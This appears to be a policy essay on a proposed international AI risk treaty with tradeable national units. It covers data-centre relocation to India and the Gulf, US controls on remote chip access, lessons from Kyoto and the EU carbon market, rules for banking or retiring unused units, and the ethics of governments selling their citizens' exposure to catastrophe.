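If countries could trade units freely at one price, having an unused share would attract very little AI development. Suppose a data centre needs units worth $50 million a year. A company building it in Texas would have to buy them. If the company built it in India, the government could give it the units, but would lose the $50 million it could have earned by selling them to the United States. This would be an ordinary subsidy, which India could offer in cash without any treaty.

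India might well offer free units to developers that move there. It already gives data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. Giving units away would also cost India less if it had trouble selling them. And if the American government bought too few units in order to keep the price down, some American developers would have none and could get them only by moving.

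A financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues gives an idea of how large the subsidy would have to be. It estimates the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. An American site is worth roughly $10 billion, and each year of delay costs it about $543 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, the United States second and India fifth, but a one-year delay would put the United States behind India.

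In this model, an Indian site is worth less than an American one, but by under $543 million. If units for an American site cost more than that over its lifetime and India gave them away, India would be the better location. The model relies on many assumptions and public data, and its site is smaller than those that companies now use to train frontier models. But its results suggest that free units could change the choice of location if they were worth about 5% of a data centre's value.

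### What would hold development back?

Electricity is the main obstacle in the countries with the most unused shares. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the American company Colt began operating a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in thirteen months.

India is getting faster at developing data centres. Google announced a one-gigawatt, $15 billion project in the coastal city of Visakhapatnam less than a year after its engineers first visited, according to Mint's *Inside Google's Vizag data centre*. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, plans a 1.5-gigawatt, $17 billion cluster in the same area and expects to open the first phase in October 2028 (Mint's *Why Google-Adani, Reliance are turning to Vizag*). The state government refunds its sales tax on equipment and pays 10% of the cost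 of machinery. Across the country in Jamnagar, Reliance and Meta are developing a smaller, 168-megawatt site (Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026)).

These companies are coming to India without any treaty, and many of the data centres will probably run models for Indian users instead of training new ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training it does not. A populous country will therefore attract data centres for everyday use anyway. If the treaty counted all AI computing power, those data centres would use up part of India's surplus.

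The Gulf has the opposite problem, with money and fast approvals but few people. The Emirates take about 22 months to get a project running, compared with 24 in the United States, but building everything they have announced would require about ten times their equal share. They are also in a war zone, where Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain in March 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover.

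Africa would have the largest surplus but is furthest from being able to use it. Nigeria's grid usually delivers between four and six gigawatts to more than 230 million people, so a one-gigawatt data centre would take about a fifth of that supply. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, announced plans for about 15,000 Nvidia chips in five countries over several years, while OpenAI's Abilene site alone had an estimated 100,000 chips by December of that year.

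A shortage of skilled staff would slow construction more than research, because engineers in California can run a training job in India over the internet. Protecting the model's weights from a distance is harder. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing employees and getting into the building. A developer might not want to keep something so valuable in a country where it doesn't trust the police.

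### The developers who have already moved

Chinese companies have shown that AI training can move abroad quickly when it is restricted at home, although the restriction came from the United States rather than their own government. American export controls stopped them buying the best Nvidia chips, so many rented chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to train their models (Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who cites the White House (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

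The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Chinese companies went abroad to get chips, and nothing suggests that they wanted to escape safety rules. But a developer that needed permits could rent computing capacity abroad in the same way.

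The United States has responded by applying a headquarters rule to computing power. It already required licences for sending advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. In May 2026 the government confirmed that the requirement covered those companies' subsidiaries abroad (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

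A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this to rented chips. According to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026), it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives such companies more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule applies based on the customer's ultimate parent company and can cover chips that a data centre has already installed. A licence is also needed if someone else uses the chips to train a model and then supplies it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

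An AI treaty could copy this wording, including its treatment of parent companies, but it would then have the same loopholes. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* notes that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that some of them are seeking access there and in Europe through local firms with no obvious connection to China.

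The rule also shows how little control a host country has over its own data centres. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with American headquarters (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Chinese customers dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented AI computing, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). By 1 December Nvidia had told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Indonesia has about 3.5% of the world's people and would have plenty of unused units, but a developer couldn't use them without getting chips there.

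The United States has instead loosened its controls on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced that exporting the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would require a licence (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The November rule removed that control (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so American companies now have one fewer legal reason to keep their weights in the country.

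### Carbon leakage and "AI leakage"

Carbon leakage happens when a factory moves to a country with weaker climate rules and keeps polluting there. The European Union feared this when it began requiring factories to hold emission allowances in 2005, but researchers have found little sign of it. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in manufacturing trade that the scheme had caused leakage. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied 1,122 multinational companies between 2007 and 2014 and found no evidence that they had shifted emissions out of Europe.

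But for most of those years an allowance cost less than €20, and factories received many for free. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if permits were expensive. AI development is also easier to move than steel production. A blast furnace can last for decades. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and companies replace them every three to six years and could install the new ones in another country each time.

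Bornstein and Bedi predict that AI companies would relocate if they had to buy permits, and call this "AI leakage". They offer no data on it. Their remedy is to give companies allowances for free, using a formula from emissions trading:

free allowances = the company's computing output × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the electricity that an efficient company would need per computing operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but officials could raise it for a company that seemed likely to leave or lower it for one that had broken the rules. A company that uses less electricity per operation than the benchmark has allowances left over, which it can sell or save. The scheme covers only running models for customers, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computing would hurt research.

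A mathematical proof shows that a company will do less computing if allowances have a price. In the simplest case, if the combined cost of power and allowances per operation quadruples, the company halves its computing. The number of free allowances doesn't change this, because a company can sell any it doesn't use. In theory, then, governments could use free allowances to discourage companies from moving without removing the incentive to economise.

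The proof treats a company's free allowances as a fixed number, but under the formula a company that does more computing gets more of them. This weakens the incentive to cut back. It also lets the total number of allowances grow with the industry, which is tolerable in a scheme to promote efficiency but would defeat the purpose of a ceiling on catastrophic risk. Because the scheme exempts training, it also would not limit the risk that a model escapes before its release.

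Free allowances would also be expensive for the United States under equal national shares. It would have only about 4% of the world's units to give away, so the government would have to buy any others its companies needed from other countries before giving them away. European experience suggests it could give free allowances only to companies that might really leave. Ralf Martin and colleagues interviewed managers at about 760 firms in six European countries and concluded that the EU had given away far more allowances than it needed to keep companies from relocating.

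Leakage in the European sense would be possible only if some countries stayed outside the treaty. If the United States and India were both members and a company moved from California to India, it would use India's units, and the register would still show the world within its limit. But the real risk could rise if India supervised the company less well.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have long chosen which country's safety rules apply to them. A ship must follow the laws of the country where it is registered, and many countries will register a foreigner's ship for a fee. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but doesn't define the term. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

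In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker with an American owner, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones. They now publish each flag country's inspection record, and ships from countries with poor records face more inspections. Ports had to give countries that sell their flags a reason to be careful, but such countries can perform well. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both been on the list of the best performers.

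Surplus states would have a similar temptation. A government that had attracted a $15 billion data centre might hesitate to stop a training run, especially if the company could move to another country with spare units. It might also have only a few officials who could understand a safety test.

The United States and the European Union could play the role that ports play in shipping by banning the sale of any model trained at an uninspected site. This would work against developers who needed American or European customers. It would do less about accidents during training, because a port can detain an unsafe tanker before it leaks, but a sales ban comes too late for a model that has already escaped. The treaty's own inspectors would have to be inside the data centre from the start, whichever country it was in.

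### What could the host gain?

Data centres employ few people for what they cost. In August 2026, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh approved another AI data centre in Visakhapatnam that will cost ₹31,387 crore (about $3.3 billion) and employ up to 1,000 people (Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026)). That is at least $3.3 million per job. If such a site used units that India could have sold for $50 million a year, each job would cost India $50,000 a year in lost sales, compared with an income per person of around $3,000.

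Tax revenue could be worth more to the host country than the jobs, but a twenty-year tax holiday gives much of it away. It is also uncertain how much expertise the country would gain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host can require foreign companies to work with local partners and share knowledge, and that hosting may attract researchers. They also warn that hosting does not give the country control over the models that foreigners train there.

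The best argument for hosting is political. A government can inspect a building on its own territory, and a company that has spent billions on it can't easily leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country with even a few percent of the world's AI computing power could exert real pressure by credibly threatening to switch that power off. Hosting would therefore give India some say over safety rules, whereas a country that only sold units would have to rely on what the sales contract or treaty allowed.

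Countries with unused shares would gain more if they owned the project. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized countries pool their chips, money and researchers to build frontier models together. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A group that included India or Indonesia could use those countries' units and would not have to buy any. But the group would also compete with existing developers, who might respond by taking more risks.

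### How could governments tell whether hosting was worth it?

No country has permits for AI risk yet, so nobody has measured how many developers would move to get them. Once trading began, researchers could compare data centres that needed permits with those that didn't. If only those that needed permits shifted towards countries with unused ones when permit prices rose, the treaty would probably be the cause. If both kinds shifted, cheaper power or faster approvals would be a better explanation.

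To find out whether moving AI development made it more dangerous, inspectors could compare sites that the same company ran in different countries. They would need to count security breaches, skipped safety tests and the times officials stopped a training run. A low number of reported incidents could mean good safety or bad reporting, so inspectors would also have to run surprise tests. To show how much it benefited, a host country should publish the tax it received after incentives, the number of senior technical jobs its citizens held, and the price it could have got for the units.

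The American rule on rented chips may provide some earlier evidence. If Chinese developers go back to training at home on Chinese chips, as DeepSeek is reportedly doing with its next model, that would suggest a headquarters rule can stop companies from relocating to avoid a limit. If they keep renting abroad through companies with hidden owners, an AI treaty would need a public register of who owns and rents the world's large data centres before it could rely on such a rule.

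## What should happen to shares that nobody uses?

Even if countries could sell and lease their shares freely, some would probably end the year with unused units. A treaty could let these units expire. It could let the owner retire them, which cancels them permanently, or bank them for a later year. Or an international body could pass them to countries that want more. The choice affects how much risk the world faces and when.

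### Four rules and one example

Suppose the allowance is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and countries use only half of it. If the owners retire the other half, the yearly risk is 0.05%. If an international body gives the unused half to developers who use it, the risk rises to 0.1%. If the owners bank it for ten years, they accumulate 0.5%, which together with the next year's allowance permits a risk of 0.6% in year eleven.

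| Rule | Risk in each of the first ten years | Risk in year eleven | Chance of catastrophe over eleven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse or retirement | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| Reallocation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Banking, then using everything | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Over the whole period, banking is as dangerous as reallocation, but more than half of the danger comes in the last year.

The rules also give countries different reasons to act.

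| Rule | Who decides | Effect on total risk | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | the treaty, automatically | falls by whatever is unsold at the end of the year | sell at almost any price before the deadline |
| Retirement | the owner | falls by the amount retired | retire if the extra safety is worth more than the price |
| Reallocation | an international body | returns to the ceiling if developers use everything | owners hurry to sell, while buyers wait for free units |
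| Banking | the owner | moves to a later year | save if the price seems likely to rise |

Lapse and retirement have the same effect in the example only because half the units stay unsold. In practice, a deficit state could buy most of them cheaply in December and use them.

A country could refuse to sell its units and let them expire, which would protect people just as well as retiring them. But buyers could keep pressing it to sell until the last day of the year, and a new government might give in. Retiring the units in January would prevent this. A country could also retire its right to future units, though that would bind later governments as firmly as a permanent sale.

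### Is a saved risk safer later?

Banking does little harm to the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide that a factory saves in 2026 and emits in 2036 has nearly the same long-run effect as one emitted in 2026.

With AI, delay has a clear benefit if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because people live longer before it happens. In the example, banking and reallocation lead to almost the same chance of catastrophe by the end of year eleven. But banking postpones much of the danger, which gives the average person about ten extra days of life over the period.

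The other effects depend on what a unit measures. If inspectors could measure probability exactly, a saved 0.5% would still be 0.5% in year eleven, and better safety methods would let developers do more with it. If units stand for computing power, the risk each one carries can change while it is saved. If better safety methods halved that risk every five years, a unit saved in year one would carry a quarter of its original risk in year eleven. If better algorithms doubled the risk every five years instead, the unit would carry four times its original risk.

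A later catastrophe might also be worse. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen could kill millions of people, but the survivors could still change the rules. If a more capable system permanently escaped human control, people might never be able to correct the mistake. A treaty that counts both simply as catastrophes would let a country that hasn't used its allowed risk of a pandemic save it and later take an equal risk of extinction.

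Savings also make it harder for governments to tighten the rules. Suppose that after a near-accident in year eight, they halve the allowance to 0.05% from year nine. Countries would already have banked 0.4%, eight years' worth of the new allowance. Unless the treaty let governments cancel those savings, the lower limit might make no difference for a long time.

### How much power would retirement give surplus states?

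India would hold 17.8% of the allowance. If it retired its whole share and everyone else used theirs, the world's yearly risk would fall from 0.1% to about 0.082%. If the African Union's members also retired theirs, the risk would fall to about 0.063%, and together these countries would have lowered the world's limit by more than a third without needing to win a vote.

Countries that retire their shares would give up the income from selling them. Suppose again that the whole allowance is worth $100 billion a year and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. India could sell its share for about $18 billion a year. Retiring it would save an average of about 260,000 Indian lives a year, and more than a million elsewhere. A government could reasonably prefer saving those lives to receiving the money.

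A small country would have much less reason to retire its share. A country with a thousandth of India's population could earn $18 million by selling its share, the same amount per person as India. But retiring the share would save only about one of its own citizens every four years on average. It would do better to sell and hope that India retires its share. Small surplus states might therefore retire their shares only if they all agreed to do so together.

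Deficit states would anticipate retirements when they negotiated the allowance. Suppose the American government wants developers to be able to create a total risk of 0.1%, and expects other countries to retire half of whatever the treaty permits. It would insist on an allowance of 0.2%. If the surplus states then retired half, the risk would be 0.1%. But if they needed money and sold everything, the risk would be 0.2%, twice what it would have been under a treaty without the right to retire shares.

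To reduce this pressure, the treaty could limit retirement to, say, a quarter of the allowance each year. Developers would know that at least 0.075% would remain available, but surplus states would lose some of their power. Alternatively, surplus states could promise to sell a set amount if deficit states accepted a lower ceiling. Either arrangement would have to last beyond the first negotiation, because deficit states could also demand a larger allowance when the treaty was renewed.

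### The surplus Kyoto allowances

The Kyoto Protocol let countries bank all their unused allowances for its second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. By the end of the first period they had saved about 13 billion, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. Point Carbon (2012), a market research company, estimated that Russia had 5.9 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland nearly 0.8 billion. Most of this surplus came from generous targets, and the recession added to it in western Europe.

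Kollmuss (2013) warns in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* that if countries with new targets had used the full surplus, they could have met Kyoto-style targets until well after 2020 without cutting emissions any further.

At the Doha climate conference in 2012, governments let countries keep their savings of unused emission allowances but restricted their use. A country with a target for the second period could use its own savings if its emissions exceeded its new allowance. It could buy other countries' savings only up to 2% of its original first-period allowance. Countries without a new target could not sell savings to countries that had one, which shut Russia out of the market. Six governments, including those of Australia and Japan, promised not to buy any savings, and the European Union's climate law did not allow their use.

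Point Carbon estimated that Russia's absence left at most 7.3 billion allowances to carry over. Kollmuss's later table lists a surplus of 5.7 billion for the countries that had accepted new targets. Both figures predate the final accounts.

The negotiators were stricter about new surpluses. Ukraine's proposed target would have allowed it about 706 million tonnes a year, although it had emitted about 390 million a year between 2008 and 2010. An amendment cancelled any part of a country's new allowance above its average emissions in those three years. Kollmuss reports that this would remove about 3.6 billion allowances and turn an expected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw. The amendment did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

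Under a decision published by the UNFCCC, a country that tightened its target also had to cancel the matching allowances or recalculate its total. Otherwise it could have promised a deeper cut and then sold the freed allowances to someone who would use them.

Some governments retired allowances voluntarily. In 2015 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that they would cancel about 635 million allowances. This cost them little, because hardly anyone wanted to buy them.

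The Doha decisions did not settle what would happen to savings after 2020. Under the trading rules that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021, only emission cuts made from that year onwards count, so old Kyoto allowances don't qualify. Governments made an exception for some old CDM credits, which countries may count towards their first Paris pledges if the projects were registered in 2013 or later.

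An AI treaty could copy the Doha Amendment's limits on buying other countries' saved emissions allowances, but not its rule cancelling new surpluses. A similar rule based on recent use would reduce Nigeria's equal share to almost nothing.

### The European Union's reserve

The European Union automatically cancels surplus emissions allowances. When companies hold too many unused ones, it auctions fewer and puts the difference in the Market Stability Reserve. Since 2023 it has cancelled allowances in the reserve above a threshold, recently 400 million. The reserve held more than 3 billion at the end of 2022, and the EU cancelled 2.5 billion of them the next day, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026). Those allowances would have covered nearly two years' emissions from all the companies in the scheme.

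In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling emissions allowances held in the EU carbon market's reserve. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission wanted a larger buffer for the mid-2030s, when it expects allowances to be scarce. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026) instead recommended raising the threshold above which allowances are cancelled, because a reserve without a limit could later produce a large surplus.

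Poland supported a complete halt but accepted a threshold of 700 million, according to UA.News' *EU to raise ETS withdrawal threshold to 700 million*. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records that the Parliament backed the change in November 2026 by 403 votes to 78.

This will probably stop cancellations for now. The reserve held 400 million allowances in January 2026 and was due to receive about 190 million more by August 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026). That would still leave it more than 100 million below the new threshold. High energy prices led governments to weaken a rule that was working as they intended. Governments that cancelled unused AI units would face similar pressure whenever the price of a unit rose.

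### When someone else uses what you retire

Anyone who wants to cut emissions can buy an EU emissions allowance and cancel it. But the purchase leaves companies with fewer unused allowances, so the EU's reserve takes in fewer and the EU later cancels fewer. The buyer's cancellation therefore partly replaces cancellations the EU would have made anyway.

Gerlagh and Heijmans (2019) modelled this effect in *The Buy, Bank, Burn Program*. They calculated that cancelling an allowance for one tonne straight away might reduce total emissions by only 0.4 tonnes. A buyer could achieve more by holding the allowance for several years before cancelling it, because it counts as part of the surplus during that time, and a larger surplus makes the reserve take in more allowances from the auctions.

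The reserve can also make emissions cuts backfire. Rosendahl finds in *EU ETS and the new green paradox* that extra cuts in the next few years lower total emissions, but later or permanent cuts can raise them. Companies that expect to need fewer allowances in future have less reason to save them, so they emit more now, the surplus shrinks, and the EU cancels fewer allowances. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2020) find in *An Endogenous Emission Cap Produces a Green Paradox* that any cap that depends on demand in this way has the same problem.

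The same thing could happen in an AI treaty that automatically cancelled units whenever countries had banked too many. If India retired 100 units, the treaty might cancel 60 fewer elsewhere. News that a much safer training method would be ready in 2035 could also lead developers to use their banked units before then, while their methods were still dangerous.

Governments could prevent the first problem by counting retired units as still banked when they calculated how many others to cancel. India's 100 units would then come on top of the automatic cancellations. To prevent a rush before 2035, governments would also need to limit how much risk developers could create in any one year.

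### Use it or lose it

The Law of the Sea Convention requires a form of reallocation. A coastal country controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, but if its own boats can't catch everything it permits, it must give other countries access to the rest. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the coastal country decides the total allowed catch, how much its own boats can take and who gets the remainder. A government that doesn't want foreign boats can therefore set the total no higher than its own fleet can catch.

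Nigeria could not protect an AI share in this way, because the treaty would fix the share by population and everyone would know that Nigeria had no frontier developers. An international body could take almost all of the share. If deficit states expected to receive those units free, they would have no reason to buy them earlier in the year. The treaty could require payment to Nigeria for the units, but Nigeria would still be unable to make the world safer by refusing the transfer.

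Iceland restricts how much fishing quota an owner can lease out and takes quota away from owners who don't use it. *Catch-Quota Balancing in Multispecies Individual Fishing Quotas* (Sanchirico, Holland and colleagues, 2005) explains that such rules are meant to discourage "armchair" fishermen, who own quota only to lease it out. Owners can often get around the rules by paying someone else to fish for them or by signing a lease for several years.

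In an AI treaty, nearly every state with a surplus would be like an armchair fisherman, who holds a quota but doesn't fish. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would give these states' governments a reason to invite risky projects just to keep their shares. In a fishing town, the rule might save some jobs, and the boats would still catch fish that people want to eat. But an AI project that existed only to protect a country's share would create danger for very little benefit.

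### Which rule should governments choose?

If governments mainly want to reduce the danger, they should let countries retire units at any time and have any other unused units expire at the end of the year. A minimum price would stop countries that are short of units from buying all the unused ones cheaply in December. If governments mainly want AI companies to use the full allowance, they should reallocate unused units and pay the original owners, but this would turn the limit into a target.

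Banking would help surplus states hold out for a better price. It would also help a developer who buys units for a training run in December but doesn't start until January. Fishing programmes allow something similar. Sanchirico and colleagues found that when quota owners could carry quota into another year or use other flexible arrangements, they mostly did so for a small percentage of the total catch. Limits on each arrangement helped keep the risk of overfishing acceptable.

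For AI, a saved unit should expire after one year. In the example, countries could then use the 0.05% saved in year ten and the 0.1% for year eleven, for a total of 0.15% instead of 0.6%. That is still 50% above the normal limit, so the treaty should also cap the risk in any one year at, say, 0.11%. If countries wanted to use more savings than the cap allowed, each could use the same percentage of its savings.

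Inspectors should also recalculate what a saved unit permits before anyone uses it. If a given amount of computing power has become twice as dangerous, a saved unit should permit only half as much of it. After a serious accident or a near miss, governments should be able to cancel all saved units without compensation.

Countries would accept these limits more easily before they had saved any unused shares. Poland's surplus Kyoto allowances gave it a strong reason to defend banking. For three years, according to Kollmuss, its opposition kept the European Union from agreeing on new rules.

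## May a government sell its citizens' exposure to catastrophe?

A government that sold its share would be selling permission to create risk. It could not sell its citizens' exposure to that risk, because exposure can't be transferred. But selling a share that would otherwise go unused increases the exposure of its citizens and everyone else.

In the three-country example, the world's yearly risk is 800 chances in a million if C sells its units to A, and 400 if C lets them expire. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the sale causes an average of 400,000 more deaths a year: 240,000 in C, 120,000 in B and 40,000 in A. C receives all the money, so B's people get nothing for the extra danger, and B also loses its only customer.

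A and C can reply that B signed a treaty permitting 1,000 chances in a million, so it has already agreed to more risk than the sale creates. This reply is convincing if B had a real say in the ceiling and expected developers to use all of it, but much less so if B signed under pressure or assumed that countries like C would not sell. It fails for countries that never signed.

A small seller can also claim that its sale makes no difference, because the buyer would find the units elsewhere. That may be true of each of fifty small countries, even though their sales together raise the risk a lot.

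### Is it wrong to sell the permission?

In *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), the political philosopher Robert Goodin compared pollution charges and permits to the indulgences sold by the medieval Church, which were supposed to shorten a sinner's punishment after death. According to Dirix et al. (2016), one of his objections is that nobody can decide on nature's behalf whom to pardon, so neither a regulator nor a polluter has a pardon to sell.

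This may not persuade someone who doubts that nature can forgive anyone, but for AI the objection doesn't depend on that idea, because the victims would be people. If a farmer in B has a right not to be endangered, she may be able to waive it, but C's government can't waive it for her and keep the money.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, attacked emissions trading in The New York Times a few days after the Kyoto conference. He compared it to charging a fee for littering, and feared that rich countries would no longer share the sacrifice. He later withdrew part of the comparison, because everyone emits carbon dioxide by breathing and only emitting too much is wrong. But he still worried that future cooperation would suffer if rich countries could pay others to cut emissions and change nothing at home.

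Beckerman and Pasek (2003), in *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, reject the claims that pollution is inherently immoral and that selling permits unfairly favours the rich. Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon Trading*, conclude that only objections about distributive justice survive, and that these call for reforming carbon markets, not abolishing them. They point out that some objections to trading are objections to handing out rights to use the atmosphere, whether or not anyone can sell them. Likewise, someone who thinks no government may license a global danger should object to the 100 units that A receives free as well as the 600 it buys.

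Caney and Hepburn also ask why a country must fulfil an environmental duty itself if it could pay someone else to do so. This is a good defence of carbon trading when the payment produces a real cut. If an American company pays an Indian one to emit a tonne less, the climate is no worse off than if the American company had made the cut itself. But when A buys units from C, nobody reduces any risk, because C's developers weren't creating any, so the purchase resembles an indulgence more than an ordinary carbon trade does.

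A price may also change how people behave. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they were paying for. Engineers at an AI company might similarly feel less obliged to remove a danger once the company had bought units to cover it. To prevent this, regulators could require safety measures that no company could avoid by buying units.

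### Who can consent?

Governments often impose risks on people who object. A town council may approve a chemical plant even if a third of the residents oppose it, and nobody could build a road if every citizen had a veto. A vote in C's parliament could therefore authorise some risk to C's dissenters. But the dissenters could not escape a global catastrophe by moving away, as opponents of the chemical plant can.

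Children can't consent. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation for a child if it is likely to help her, but not because the surgeon will pay them. By the same standard, a government that sells units should be able to show that the sale leaves children better off overall, which is difficult because they have the most years to lose. The government could save part of the money for people not yet born, but that would not help anyone whose birth the catastrophe prevented.

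A majority in C, however large, cannot consent on behalf of people in B. People in B have to agree through the treaty or through some separate right to object to sales.

### Sales by unelected rulers

Under international law, a country's oil belongs to its people, but in practice whoever controls the country by force can sell it. In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, Wenar (2008) argues that companies that buy from such rulers are receiving stolen goods. His main example is Equatorial Guinea, where Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979 and has sold the country's oil while most of its people have remained very poor.

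Rulers like Obiang may claim that the people agreed by staying silent. Wenar replies that silence can count as consent only if the people:

1. can find out about the sales;
2. can stop them without severe costs;
3. are not under extreme manipulation by the seller.

He illustrates the second condition with an example from the philosopher John Simmons, in which a chairman tells board members they can object to his proposal by cutting off one of their own arms. Nobody objects, but this hardly shows that they agree.

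Wenar turns the conditions into a rule that courts could apply by using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on political rights and civil liberties. He argues that nobody can legitimately sell resources from a country with a 7 on either scale. He calculates that this rule would have made more than an eighth of America's oil imports illegitimate.

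An AI registry could apply the same rule by refusing transfers from these countries, and the rule would be easier to enforce than it is for oil. If American companies won't buy Sudan's oil, Chinese companies may, so Wenar proposes taxing Chinese imports and holding the money in trust for the Sudanese. The registry could block every buyer at once. The units would then expire, and the country's people would be safer, although they would lose any income their ruler might have shared.

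But the rule would also apply to China, which has had a political rights rating of 7 for many years. China would hold 17.2% of the allowance and could not sell any of it. Since the treaty needs China's signature, negotiators would probably weaken the rule or drop it.

Wenar's rule is deliberately lenient, and many governments that pass it still treat their people badly. Caney and Hepburn suggest that the decision to buy emission permits from an unjust state depends on whether the trade would improve its victims' lives, whether a refusal would encourage reform, and how much weight to give to self-determination. In *Conceptualizing the curse*, Nili thinks democracies should refuse to trade with severely oppressive rulers for the sake of their own integrity, even if the refusal changes nothing abroad. The case for refusing is stronger with AI than with oil, because a sale of risk endangers people's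 lives as well as taking something they own. Their silence should therefore count even less as consent.

### The trade in toxic waste

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed a memo that appeared to recommend moving polluting industries to poor countries. *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers 1991) measured the cost of unhealthy pollution by the earnings people lose to illness and death. Pollution costs least by that measure where wages are lowest, and the memo called the logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable". It added that Africa's thinly populated countries were "vastly UNDER-polluted", and that people worry less about a slight risk of prostate cancer where many children die before the age of five.

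The Economist printed the passage under the title "Let them eat pollution", according to Global Policy Forum. Lant Pritchett, a younger economist at the bank, later said he had written it as an ironic aside in a seven-page memo and that someone had removed the context before leaking it. Summers took responsibility for what he had signed but called the basic sentiment "obviously all wrong" (Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001)).

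The memo anticipated moral objections and answered that people could raise the same ones against almost any of the bank's proposals for freer trade. This challenge is fair, because anyone who would let a poor country sell shirts made for low wages, but not let it accept waste for money, has to explain the difference.

In 1988 Nigerians discovered thousands of drums of toxic waste from Italy in the port town of Koko, where a man had rented out his yard to store them for about $100 a month. The Basel Convention, which governments adopted the following year, requires an exporter to obtain the importing country's written consent before shipping hazardous waste. In 1995 its members agreed on an amendment banning such exports from rich countries to poorer ones, even if the importing government consents. The ban took effect in December 2019 and binds only the countries that have accepted it. The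 United States has not ratified the original convention.

The members therefore decided that a poor government's consent did not protect its people well enough. An official might take a bribe, or a government might be too short of money to refuse. Both could happen with AI units, which would be easier to sell because the government would not need a burial site.

But exporting waste moves the danger to another country. Until Nigeria made Italy take the drums back later in 1988, they endangered people in Koko instead of people in Italy. Buying AI units doesn't move the danger, so nobody can confine an AI catastrophe to the countries with the lowest wages. A sale of AI units also endangers people in countries outside the deal, such as Peru, which a waste deal between Italy and Nigeria doesn't do. That is why the importing country's consent could in principle resolve most of what is wrong with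 a waste deal but could never do the same for an AI sale.

### What is a small risk of death worth?

When American agencies decide on safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) uses this figure to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's income. Avoiding a 0.1% risk would be worth $10,000.

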